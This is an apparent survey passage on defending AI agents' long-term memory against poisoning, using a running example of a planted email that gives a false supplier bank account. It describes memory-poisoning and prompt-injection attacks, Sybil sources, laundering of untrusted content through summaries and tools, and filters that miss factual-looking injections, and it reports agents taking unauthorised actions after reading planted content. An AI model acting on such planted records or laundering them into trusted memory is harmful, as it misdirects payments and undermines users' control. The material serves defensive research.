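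Merging the copies before the model sees them is safer than labeling them as copies. Metales and colleagues added a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims fell from 76% to zero, but the note made no significant difference for Llama 3.2 or phi4.

In a further test, Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies.

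| False claims accepted | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without grouping | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| Grouped, attacker reprints the report | 9% | 7% |
| Grouped, attacker rewrites the report | 14% | 9% |
| Grouped, attacker rewrites it and invents details | 34% | 25% |

Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 and 10 points in the two models. Grouping worked less well against copies with invented details because the detector treated names that an earlier report lacked as a sign of fresh reporting.

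*Grading the Narrators* (2026) lets agreement raise a claim's grade only when the supporting chains have different narrators, model families and upstream sources, and each chain meets a minimum grade. It also caps how far agreement can raise the grade. The system left the grade unchanged in eight control cases where corroboration should not have counted, including cases with a shared model family or a shared upstream source. The tests did not include naturally weak claims, so they mainly show that the mechanism follows its own rules.

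### Detecting copies

When nobody recorded where a text came from, a system has to infer its origin. Comparing the text with other sources finds simple copies. Metales and colleagues compared overlapping five-word sequences in 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the linked pairs they examined were agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The method recognised 92% of reprints that had been shortened and had their credits removed. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it recognised none of the rewrites.

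Text matching's weakness on rewritten text is serious for agent memory, because consolidation is rewriting by a language model, and text matching could easily miss that E comes from D. The test based on new names did much better on the rewrites, separating them almost perfectly from independent reports of the same event, but it recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source in the ordinary way. If the agent saves the origin when it writes the record, nobody has to infer it later.

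Shared mistakes are another clue that sources are not independent. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava developed this idea from 2009 onwards in work on truth discovery, the task of finding correct values when databases disagree. Shared false values are much stronger evidence of dependence than shared true values, because accurate sources often agree without copying, while sources that make mistakes independently can be wrong in many different ways.

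A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong values at random. Two independent sources both give the right value 49% of the time, while a source and its copy do so 70% of the time, so a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 1.4. Independent sources give the same wrong value 0.9% of the time, compared with 30% for a source and its copy, so a shared error multiplies the odds by about 33.

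Since the system doesn't know in advance which values are false, it alternates between estimating the true values and using them to estimate each source's accuracy and who copied whom. Each new estimate of the true values gives copied values less weight. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds that a source may have copied part of its data if it is much more or less accurate on the items it shares with another source than on the rest. In the case study in *Data Fusion* (2015), copy detection significantly improved the accuracy of the recovered values. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) made the method fast enough to check thousands of sources in seconds.

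*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes fails to detect copying when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to find. Detection is also harder when sources copy through intermediaries or when several copy from the same one. In an agent's memory, many senders also contribute only one or two records. A single match on Halden's account number doesn't show whether the user read the register. If the user and the register also had the same wrong postcode for Halden, copying would be a good guess.

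### Answering from each source separately

Another approach keeps the records apart while the model reads them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, an early defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In one version, the system extracts keywords from these answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords alone. A malicious passage can influence its own group's answer, but any instructions it contains cannot affect how the model reads the other groups.

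This limit on influence allows a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. With one malicious passage among ten, RobustRAG on Mistral-7B was certain to answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever the malicious passage contained. For questions with short free-form answers, the guaranteed share was 26% to 38% on the same model. In actual attacks, the attacker's chosen answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the worst cases without the defence. The defence made answering take 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guaranteed share fell as the number of malicious passages grew, and reached zero when five of the ten were malicious.

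RobustRAG groups passages that are adjacent in the ranking, and by default each passage forms its own group. It would therefore give D, E and F three votes against two for B and C. Forming one group per origin would fix this if the system knew the origins.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) follows the same approach but uses the ranking as a sign of reliability. It gets an answer from each document, has another model test every pair of answers for contradiction, and looks for a large set of documents whose answers don't conflict, favouring higher-ranked ones. In the Halden store, it would probably choose D, E and F because they form the larger consistent set and similarity search also ranks them higher.

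### A-MemGuard's consensus check

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of agreement to agent memory. It retrieves several records and has the model explain how each one, on its own, bears on the request. It then reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations and scores how far that chain departs from the others. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the record from the agent and saves its chain as a "lesson". If a later plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan before acting.

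The approach can catch a record that looks harmless by itself. "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice until the agent reads a phishing email, when it leads to a different action than the other records do. Wei and colleagues assume that most stored records are benign, which makes the harmful one stand out.

Tests of the defence used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. On a health-records agent under AgentPoison, an attack that plants records for particular queries to trigger, success at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to between 0% and 2.13%. These figures fit the headline claim of a reduction of over 95%. The attack's end-to-end success, which matters more to the user, fell from 100% to between 6.38% and 36.17%. The success rate of another attack, which plants records through ordinary-looking conversations, fell from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66%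 to 23% on Llama.

The effect on ordinary work varied. Accuracy on the health-records tasks rose by 1.3 points in one configuration and fell by 1.5 to 11.7 points in the other three. On general questions, it rose in three of four. In one setup, raising the number of retrieved records (k) from 2 to 8 also cut end-to-end attack success from 42.13% to 4.25%, as one would expect if most of the additional records are benign.

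Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that the method does not fit memories made up of facts, because they have no comparable chains of reasoning. In the Halden records, for example, the assistant looks up an account and pays it whether the record gives 4417 or 9902, so only the number differs. If the check did compare the numbers, it would probably treat 4417 as the outlier, since three of the five records that give an account give 9902.

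A store may also hold just one record on a subject. *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard, had to skip the consensus check in such cases because there was nothing to compare the record with. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the defence also fails once an attacker has planted so many consistent records that they form the majority. The method therefore seems better suited to spotting an odd procedure among many past examples than to choosing between two account numbers.

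### Hard cases

Counting origins works only if one party can't easily pose as several. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts, and each account can word its claim differently. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents on public blockchains and found that asking for evidence does little if nobody verifies it. Reviewers could write anything in the proof field. On the Base blockchain, the paper flagged 92.6% of the reviews that claimed proof of payment as Sybil reviews, the same share as among reviews with no evidence.

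Coordinated sources may leave traces in their metadata, which *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) examines on the grounds that existing defences look only at content. For example, a store might count accounts as one origin if they appeared on the same day and wrote about the same supplier within minutes of each other. Honest colleagues who have just left the same meeting could show a similar pattern, so it is better to cap the combined weight of such accounts than to delete their records. Metales and colleagues leave open the case of separate sources that agree to tell the same lie without copying each other.

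Counting origins can undervalue a lone expert, since a correct claim may have just one origin. If a source is right 95% of the time, its report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19. Three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time together multiply the odds by 12.7, and four by 29.6. The expert should therefore prevail over three such sources but not over four. A system that gives each origin one vote would side with the majority as soon as two ordinary sources disagreed with the expert. The system should therefore weight origins by reliability as well as count them, and it needs better evidence of the expert's reliability than a confident tone.

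Quotas can create a false balance. Suppose the register and a signed bank letter both give 4417, and an anonymous web page gives 9902. A quota may rightly include the web page, but showing one record for each number could make the dispute look even. To avoid implying equal weight, the system would need to show how many origins support each number and what kind they are. It might also leave out sources too weak to change the answer, although this risks hiding the first sign that the number has changed.

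Some facts have only one possible origin. If a user tells the assistant that she prefers morning meetings or is afraid of flying, no register can confirm it, and requiring a second origin would make the assistant ignore her. Such records need an exemption from corroboration, but the exemption has to depend on how the record arrived, since planted instructions like those Microsoft found can look like a user's wishes. The assistant can accept a preference that the user typed without corroboration, but should not do the same for one reported by a web page. The exemption should also cover only facts about the user herself, because she can be wrong about facts such as Halden's account number, which belongs to another company.

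## Trust tiers and trust boundaries

An assistant that accepts a user's stated preference without corroboration has to know that the user stated it. With content-based trust, the assistant judges this from the record's text, such as a firm tone, plausible details or the words "confirmed by finance". With provenance-based trust, it relies on what the system logged when the text came in, such as whether it came through the user's chat window, a company database or an outside email.

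An attacker who writes a text can include any sign of reliability that a content-based check looks for. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a language model score claims for reliability from 0 to 1 according to their wording. False claims in an authoritative style averaged 0.96, while hedged ones averaged 0.25. Singh wrote the claims and built the scorer, so the result shows that an attacker can game such a score but doesn't measure how often a real product would be fooled. The sender of the Halden email can write anything in it, but would have to break into the system that keeps the log to change the entry showing that the email came from outside the company.

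A trust tier is the level of trust that the system assigns to a record based on the channel it came through. A trust boundary is a point where content from a less trusted channel enters a more trusted part of the system, such as when the assistant saves an outside email to its own memory.

### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for MITRE set out the basic rule that low-integrity data must not alter high-integrity data. His model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under his strict policy, a program may not write to anything above its own level or read anything below it. The ban on reading keeps a trusted program from copying bad data into an important file.

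Under the strict policy, a purchasing assistant could pay invoices or read outside email, but not both. Biba also described a looser "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. After opening the Halden email, the assistant could still take notes, though only at the email's level. An assistant that reads outside email every day would soon be doing all its work at the lowest level. Newer designs for agent memory therefore attach levels to individual records or claims. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, extends Biba's principle across sessions. The system fixes a record's level when it writes the record, and no later rewording can raise it.

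### An example tier table

A tier table needs one column for how likely a record is to be true and another for whether the agent may follow instructions in it, because these are separate questions. A table for the Halden store might look like this.

| Channel | Halden record | Trust in its account numbers | May it instruct the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's settings | A (rule on changed accounts) | Not applicable, since A gives no number | Yes |
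| User's own messages | B (4417) | Medium | Yes, within the administrator's rules |
| Supplier register, over an authenticated connection | C (4417) | High | No |
| Outside email | D (9902) | Low | No |
| Assistant's own summaries | E (9902) | Same as the source, here low | No more than the source |
| Open web | F (9902) | Lowest | No |

The register is the best source for account numbers, but if someone typed "pay all invoices today" into its notes field, the assistant should not obey. The user may give orders but could misremember an account number. Trust in a claim also depends on the subject, since the register doesn't record when the user likes to hold meetings.

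Published designs often cover only one of the two columns. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, rank records in six levels: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. These levels determine what a record can justify. An external record can justify a lookup, but a purchase or a password change needs a user-confirmed record. Singh's tiers instead measure how far to believe a claim.

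### Weighting search results by source

The simplest way to use tiers in retrieval is to multiply each record's similarity to the query by a weight for its source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They chose the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system first fetched three times as many documents as it needed, so reweighting could bring in documents that similarity alone would have left out.

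Precision at 5, the share of the first five results that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72 with the weights. The test had only ten queries, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The weights did much less to keep out ten misleading documents the researchers had planted. The planted documents' share of the top five places fell only from 32% to 28%, although all ten had low-weight labels. On two queries their share rose, perhaps because the weights also pushed down honest documents from low-rated sources. An attacker who can give a document a false source label avoids the penalty.

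For the Halden question, suppose the email has a similarity of 0.90 and a source weight of 0.3, so it scores 0.27. The register scores 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72, the user's remark 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the administrator's rule 0.40 × 1.0 = 0.40. If the summary has a similarity of 0.85 and the same weight as the email, it scores about 0.26. With k = 3, the model now receives the register, the remark and the rule. It no longer receives any sign that Halden may have changed banks, which would be a serious omission if the email were genuine.

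### Belief updating with reliabilities

Ranking determines which records the model sees, but a system can also use trust to work out which value is most likely. Singh's system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as each account number Halden might have. Every report has a reliability r. When a report gives one of n possible values, Nous multiplies that value's probability by r and each other value's by (1 − r)/(n − 1), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If 4417 and 9902 are the only possible values and are equally likely, a report of 4417 with a reliability of 0.9 raises its probability from 50% to 90%.

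At first, the method added nothing over simply keeping the newest value. Singh compared the two on 385 questions about three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory over long conversations. A language model judge scored the full system at 69.62 and the newest-wins version at 72.46, while a stricter measure based on word overlap gave 36.77 and 36.27. LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory claims from sources of different quality, and Nous had been giving every report the same reliability.

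Singh then added an extractor that estimated reliability from wording, lowering the estimate for "maybe" and raising it for "confirmed". The new test had 60 invented scenarios in which people made statements, some of them false, about a changing fact. The table shows how often each method gave the correct current value.

| Scenario | Newest wins | Most frequent wins | Model reading every statement | Nous with reliabilities |
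|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some false claims | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Reliable and unreliable claims conflict | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Fact clearly changes | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact changed only recently | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| False claims confident, true ones hedged | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

Across the first four kinds of scenario, Nous averaged 100%, against 67% for newest-wins and 90% for the model that read everything. Its lead came entirely from the two kinds with noisy or conflicting claims. But Singh had written all four so that confident statements tended to be true. Nous was always wrong in the fifth kind, where confident statements tended to be false.

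### Capping reliability by channel

To stop an attacker from exploiting the extractor, Singh capped the reliability of each report at the tier of its channel:

r = min(provenance, content)

A confident email with a content score of 0.96 on a channel with a trust tier of 0.2 gets a reliability of 0.2. A hedged remark with a content score of 0.25 on a channel with a tier of 0.9 gets a reliability of 0.25. Wording can therefore lower reliability but never raise it above the channel's tier.

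Singh simulated a flood of false reports against a belief supported by four trusted reports. The false reports came through a channel with a trust tier of 0.2. Each figure below is the attacker's success rate over 400 trials.

| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
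| Reliability capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave all sources equal trust but kept the same Bayesian update, the attacker again succeeded every time, so the protection came from the tiers rather than the update. The data were synthetic, and an oracle assigned each channel its correct tier, which a real system would have to work out for itself. The results therefore show what correct tiers can do, but they don't show whether a deployed system could assign tiers correctly.

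### The limit on repeated reports

Singh reports that the cap held against any number of false reports on channels with a tier of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. The paper does not derive this limit, but the following derivation gets it from the paper's update rule. Compare the reported value with any one rival. The report multiplies the first value's probability by r and the rival's by (1 − r)/(n − 1), so it multiplies the odds between them by

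r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

This factor is greater than 1 whenever r(n − 1) > 1 − r, which simplifies to r > 1/n. Above that point, each repeated report makes its claim more probable, and enough of them will overturn any earlier belief. The limit is therefore one half only when there are two possible values. Singh's figures fit the two-value case. If the four trusted reports were each 0.9 reliable, 50 false reports would need a tier of about 0.54 to overcome them.

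Facts with more possible values are less well protected. With ten candidate account numbers, the limit is 0.1, so a report from a channel with a tier of 0.2 raises the odds of the number it gives, multiplying them by 0.2 × 9 / 0.8 = 2.25. Four trusted reports with a reliability of 0.9 give the true number odds of 81⁴ to 1, or about 43 million to 1, but 22 false reports from the 0.2 channel would reverse them if they all gave the same wrong number.

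When there are two possible values and r is below one half, a report lowers the odds of the value it gives. At r = 0.2, each report of 9902 divides that number's odds by four, so 50 of them would make the system more certain of 4417. This makes sense for a source that is wrong more often than right, but a low tier usually means that nobody knows how reliable the channel is. An email correctly confirming 4417 would also lower that number's odds, and an attacker could discredit the correct number by repeating it through a low-tier channel.

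An uninformative source should have a reliability of 1/n, which makes the factor exactly 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Setting 1/n as the minimum would prevent a report from counting against the claim it makes. Reports from slightly more reliable sources would still add up, so the system would also need to cap the combined effect of all reports from one origin.

### The cost of capping

The cap treats a true correction the same as a false report from the same channel. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a tier of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% in scenarios with few conflicting claims and 21% in the noisiest ones. Based on the derivation, one reason may be that, with two possible values, every correction at that tier multiplies the odds of the right answer by 3/7, so repeating the correction lowers them further. If Halden really had changed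 banks and could only tell the company by email, the assistant would keep paying the old account.

Nous also loses some information because it stores facts in a fixed form instead of keeping the original text. In a test on 30 facts about a real code repository, it could answer 100% of questions with perfect extraction and 97% when a language model did the extraction. Singh regards this 3% loss as a minimum because the test showed the answering model every stored belief, whereas a real search might miss one that the extractor had filed in the wrong place.

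### Laundering

Laundering occurs when untrusted content appears more trustworthy after passing through a trusted tool, summary or agent. When Singh sent the false reports through a trusted tool, the reports took on the tool's high tier and the attacker's success rate returned to 100%. The rate fell back to 0% only when the reports kept the tier of their untrusted origin.

Louck describes three kinds of laundering. The agent may summarise an untrusted page in its own words, a trusted tool may return text taken from an untrusted source, or several untrusted records may appear to corroborate each other. Counting origins addresses the third, but the first two require the system to track where content came from as it moves.

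Laundering can undo the benefit of source weighting in the Halden store. With the email's weight of 0.3, the summary scores about 0.26. If the system treats the summary as the assistant's own note and gives it a weight of 0.7, it scores about 0.60. It then ranks second, behind the register, and pushes the administrator's rule out of the top three.

Ordinary consolidation often has this effect. Xu and colleagues had language models condense the records of tasks in which an agent had read hostile outside content. On tasks drawn from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools, 96% to 100% of the resulting memories presented that content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. Most of these memories did not lead to immediate harm. With one small model, 99% of the memories had gained authority in this way, but only 8.3% of the attacks ended in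 the unauthorised action. An agent can therefore have a low rate of successful attacks even when most of its memories are wrongly labelled.

### Where agents cross trust boundaries

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark that measures how often hostile content gets into an agent's memory and then affects a later session. It has 3,240 test cases across seven areas, such as email, web browsing and file handling. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The table groups the results by how the content reached memory. "Used later" is the share of stored items that influenced the agent's response to a related request in a new session. A range means they tried two types of attack.

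| How it reached memory | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content tells the agent to save something | 18–68% | 14–44% | 43–76% | 86–93% |
| Standing instructions to save relevant information | 8–32% | 6–12% | 65–73% | 35–42% |
| Condensing a long session | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Turning a finished task into a procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58% | 62% |

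Much of the difference between the agents comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its memory sooner and loads stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Content crosses more trust boundaries in Hermes because it enters memory more easily and then automatically reaches the system prompt, which the model trusts most.

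Filters designed to catch prompt injection missed many of these attacks. The best one, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experiences. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Such a filter relies only on the text, so it has the same weakness as any content-based measure of trust.

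The benchmark tested only one model. For email, Slack and web content, it also put the hostile text directly into the agent's context, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The percentages may be quite different for other agents, but in this test the warning label often failed to keep the hostile text out of memory.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major security risks, includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06. One of the entry's leaders illustrates the risk with MemoryTrap, Cisco's name for an attack on Claude Code. Claude Code found that some packages were missing from a project, and the developer approved their installation. Malicious code in a package then reached both the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically across projects.

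The developer had agreed to install packages for one project, but that approval also gave a package's author a way to influence later work on other projects. Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which reduced the authority of anything planted in memory. Preventing a package from writing to memory requires a separate control.

In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that a poisoned memory can also spread to other users or to subagents, which handle parts of a task. An agent that reads another's memory inherits its errors. He recommends that companies manage memory as strictly as passwords, with a recorded origin, an expiry date and explicit authorisation for each item.

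### Carrying labels through summaries

The remedy for laundering is to keep the original source's label attached to the content. Security researchers call this taint tracking, where "taint" marks data from an untrusted source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that untrusted content can still influence an agent after being reworded and stored, so searching for copied text is not enough.

Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a claim in a summary can't have more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. If a summary takes Halden's postal address from the register and its account number from the email, the address keeps the register's trust level and the account number gets the email's. The platform stores these levels outside the text, where the summarising model can't change them. Before the agent acts, a fixed program finds the records behind each detail of the action and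 checks their levels against the action's risk.

In their tests, this check allowed no unauthorised high-risk actions and let nearly all the legitimate ones through. Simpler measures failed. When the researchers only asked the summarising model to mention sources in the text, attacks on memories written by two of the models still succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Filtering the summaries afterwards didn't help because the source information was already gone. Asking a model to judge where a memory came from either blocked every legitimate action or let 98% of attacks through, depending on how strict the instructions were.

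The zero attack success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the check refuses high-risk actions that depend on external records, and the attacks were all actions of that kind. The legitimate actions all came with a recorded confirmation from the user. The tests with faulty labels are more informative. When 20% of the labels were missing, the system treated those records as untrusted. No attacks succeeded, but the success rate of legitimate actions fell to 81%. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When the system rated 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

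Read literally, the rule could also lower a value's authority because a less trusted source agrees with it. If a system merged the register's entry with a web page that also gave 4417, the number would have only the authority of the open web. Keeping the two as separate records would avoid this.

### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, handle summaries of summaries by storing each record's parents, the records that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the parent influenced the new record. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new record c takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

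trust(c) = max of trust(p) over parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w is the weight of the link and τ is a threshold the developer chooses. If every link in a chain of summaries is above the threshold, an external label at the start reaches the final summary, no matter how many times the model has reworded the text. A digital signature on each record guards against later changes to its label.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent a weight of 1. No label gets lost, but a summary that barely used the email still gets the email's level. A second language model can estimate the weights more finely, but it may rate a real influence too low. Ouyang and Hou consider a chain in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the external label survives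 three rounds of summarising but not five.

By default, MemLineage treats a record with no strongly linked parent as trusted, so a missing link is more dangerous than too much caution. If the system doesn't log that the email was in the context when the assistant wrote its summary, the summary becomes a trusted record. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on records without parents, but it also blocks some actions based on records the user legitimately stored directly, since those have no parents either.

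Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with a system that only checked signatures. MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack tested. The signature checks stopped only the kind in which the record came from an unregistered writer, and failed when the agent itself wrote and signed the harmful record. These tests followed a fixed script with no live model. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an external document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. It took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

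Tracking trust in finer detail keeps the agent much more useful. Ouyang and Hou built 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information. A rule that refused any sensitive action when the context contained untrusted text allowed none of them. Checking each detail of the action separately allowed 9 of the 13 and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. For a Halden invoice, the assistant could pay 4417 based on the register even with the email in its context, but it couldn't take the account number from the email.

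### Tools and raising a tier

Tools need the same treatment as summaries, but the system often can't see what happens inside them. Louck therefore gives a tool's output the lowest trust level among its inputs. Only tools on an approved list can produce trusted output, and only when all their inputs are trusted. This prevents content from an email from becoming trusted by passing through a trusted tool, but it also marks some correct answers as untrusted. For example, if the assistant looks up Halden in the register using the company name from the email, the result is untrusted even though the number is correct. Taking the name from the user's request would avoid the problem.

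If labels could only fall, the assistant could never act on a genuine change of bank. Louck allows the assistant to use an untrusted value in a sensitive action if at least two independent trusted sources support the value or the user authorises the specific action. The authorisation covers one payment of a stated amount to a stated account and expires once used, so nobody can change the account number afterwards and keep the approval.

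Louck reports that, in tests with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing kinds of defence and never against this design. A program also checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model of the system, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found none in which untrusted content drove a sensitive action without the required support. A further argument, done partly by hand, extends this result to larger memories. All these results assume that the system labels each channel correctly and that no attacker controls the user's approvals.

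Neither Louck's design nor Xu and colleagues' protects against a user who is deceived into giving a genuine approval. Someone who finds the Halden email convincing could authorise a payment to 9902, and the system would record a valid confirmation. The phone call in record A guards against this mistake if finance rings a number it already had rather than one from the email.

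## Recency: newer records, current facts and expired facts

A record from a trusted channel can still be out of date. The account listed for Halden in the supplier register may have been right in May and wrong in June without anyone making a mistake. Preferring newer records is less simple than it looks, because a record has several dates and the choice of date can change the answer.

### Stored time, true time and last recall

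Stored time is when the system saved a record, true time is the period during which the record's content is true, and last recall is when the system most recently retrieved the record. Database researchers have distinguished stored time from true time since the 1980s, as Yadav notes in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026).

Suppose the email had stated that Halden's new account takes effect on 1 July. On 10 June, 9902 is the most recent number by stored time, but 4417 is still current by true time. If the assistant paid a Halden invoice on 9 June, whichever record it used for that payment is the most recently recalled.

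The date of last recall depends on what people asked the assistant, not on what happened at Halden. The *Generative Agents* recency score resets when a record is recalled and then decays by a factor of 0.995 an hour, so the score of a false record that the assistant retrieves once a week never drops below 0.43, however old the record is.

Unlike a recall, a new report of the same fact can be evidence that the fact still holds. If the register lists 4417 again in June, a store can update the "last confirmed" date for that number, but leave the date unchanged when the assistant only looks the number up. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built a memory that tracks when it last observed each fact. Its ranking also included a bonus for frequently used records, but removing the bonus changed none of the 1,200 results in their main test.

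### Exponential decay

The half-life of a score is the age at which it reaches one half. For a factor of 0.995 an hour:

0.995^h = 0.5, so h = ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138 hours, or 5.8 days

| Age of record | Recency |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.89 |
| 1 week | 0.43 |
| 30 days | 0.03 |
| 1 year | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

The same decay rate can be too fast for one fact and too slow for another. If a user gave her date of birth a year ago and the assistant hasn't needed it since, the record has a recency score of almost zero, although a date of birth can't change. If a colleague books a meeting in room 12 and moves it to room 16 the next day, the old booking still has 89% of the new one's recency score, so a slightly closer match in wording could put the wrong room first.

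A developer could give each type of fact its own half-life, the time in which half the facts of that type change. If they change at a constant average rate, the probability that a fact still holds decays exponentially with its age. For example, if suppliers change banks once every ten years on average, the half-life of an account number is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 years, and a year-old number has about a 90% chance of being right. A decay factor of 0.995 an hour would be too fast for account numbers, because it would mean that half of all suppliers changed banks about every six days.

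Even with a well-chosen half-life, the recency scores of two versions of a fact barely differ once both are old. With the 138-hour half-life, a new record scores 1 and a week-old one scores 0.43, but thirty days later they score 0.027 and 0.012. If the store also holds fresh records on other subjects, rescaling won't widen that gap, and almost any difference in similarity will outweigh it.

Deng and Sinchaisri tested recency weighting on unfinished messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at", whose answers had often changed. Adding recency to keyword search reduced the share of prompts containing an outdated value only from 71.5% to 66.7%.

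### Ranking the current value first

A system can do better by finding the records that match the question and then sorting them by date. This may put the current value first, but the outdated one often remains lower in the results. Murshed (2026) measured the two effects separately in *StaleBench*.

Murshed took 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team, and added every version to a memory store in chronological order. The records in this test had no dates, and the questions asked for the current value without hinting at it. For each of the 468 test facts, Murshed checked which record ranked first, then gave the top five to a "reader", the language model that writes the answer. The readers were Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6.

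| Method | Current value first | Top five hold current and outdated values | Qwen correct | GLM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Top two results re-sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Match by name, newest first, keep old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Match by name, newest first, replace old versions | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

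The two name-matching methods returned the same first record for all 468 questions and differed only in the other four records. Replacing the old versions among those four raised accuracy by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 points for GLM, so checking only the first result would have missed the difference between the methods.

Qwen's answers scored 22.9 points lower with sorting by date than with similarity search alone. When Murshed reversed the order of the five records, sorting scored 13.9 points higher. Qwen's answers evidently depended heavily on the current record's position in the list. For facts with three or more versions, sorting put the current value first only 53.3% of the time, because re-sorting two results can't move a third to the top.

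Showing the year beside each record almost eliminated the problem. Qwen then answered 98.3% of questions correctly with either name-matching method, and GLM's gap shrank to 1.5 points. If the dates are reliable, labelling the old versions may work nearly as well as removing them.

Other experiments make labels look less dependable. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when one statement contained the current answer and the other three were unrelated. Replacing one of the unrelated statements with an outdated answer reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every error the model gave the outdated answer.

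Deng and Sinchaisri put a date on every record and, in one version, also told Qwen2-7B to use the most recent one. The instruction raised correct completions from 62.9% to 65.4%. When the search returned only current records, 84.2% of completions were correct.

The choice of facts may explain part of the disagreement. In Poikarayil and colleagues' test, the "new" answers contradicted common knowledge, so the models may have fallen back on what they learned in training. One statement, for example, named Thomas Kyd instead of Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. All these models are also much weaker than those behind today's leading agents. Until someone tests stronger ones, it is safer to remove outdated versions from ordinary results and add dates to whatever remains.

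### Supersession

Supersession marks an old record as replaced by a newer one about the same fact, so that ordinary searches no longer return it. The system first has to recognise that both records concern the same fact, and similarity is a poor guide. Yadav found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between pairs of contradictory statements and 0.80 between pairs of paraphrases. A contradiction can change a single word, as when a timeout goes from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds, while a paraphrase may change most of the words.

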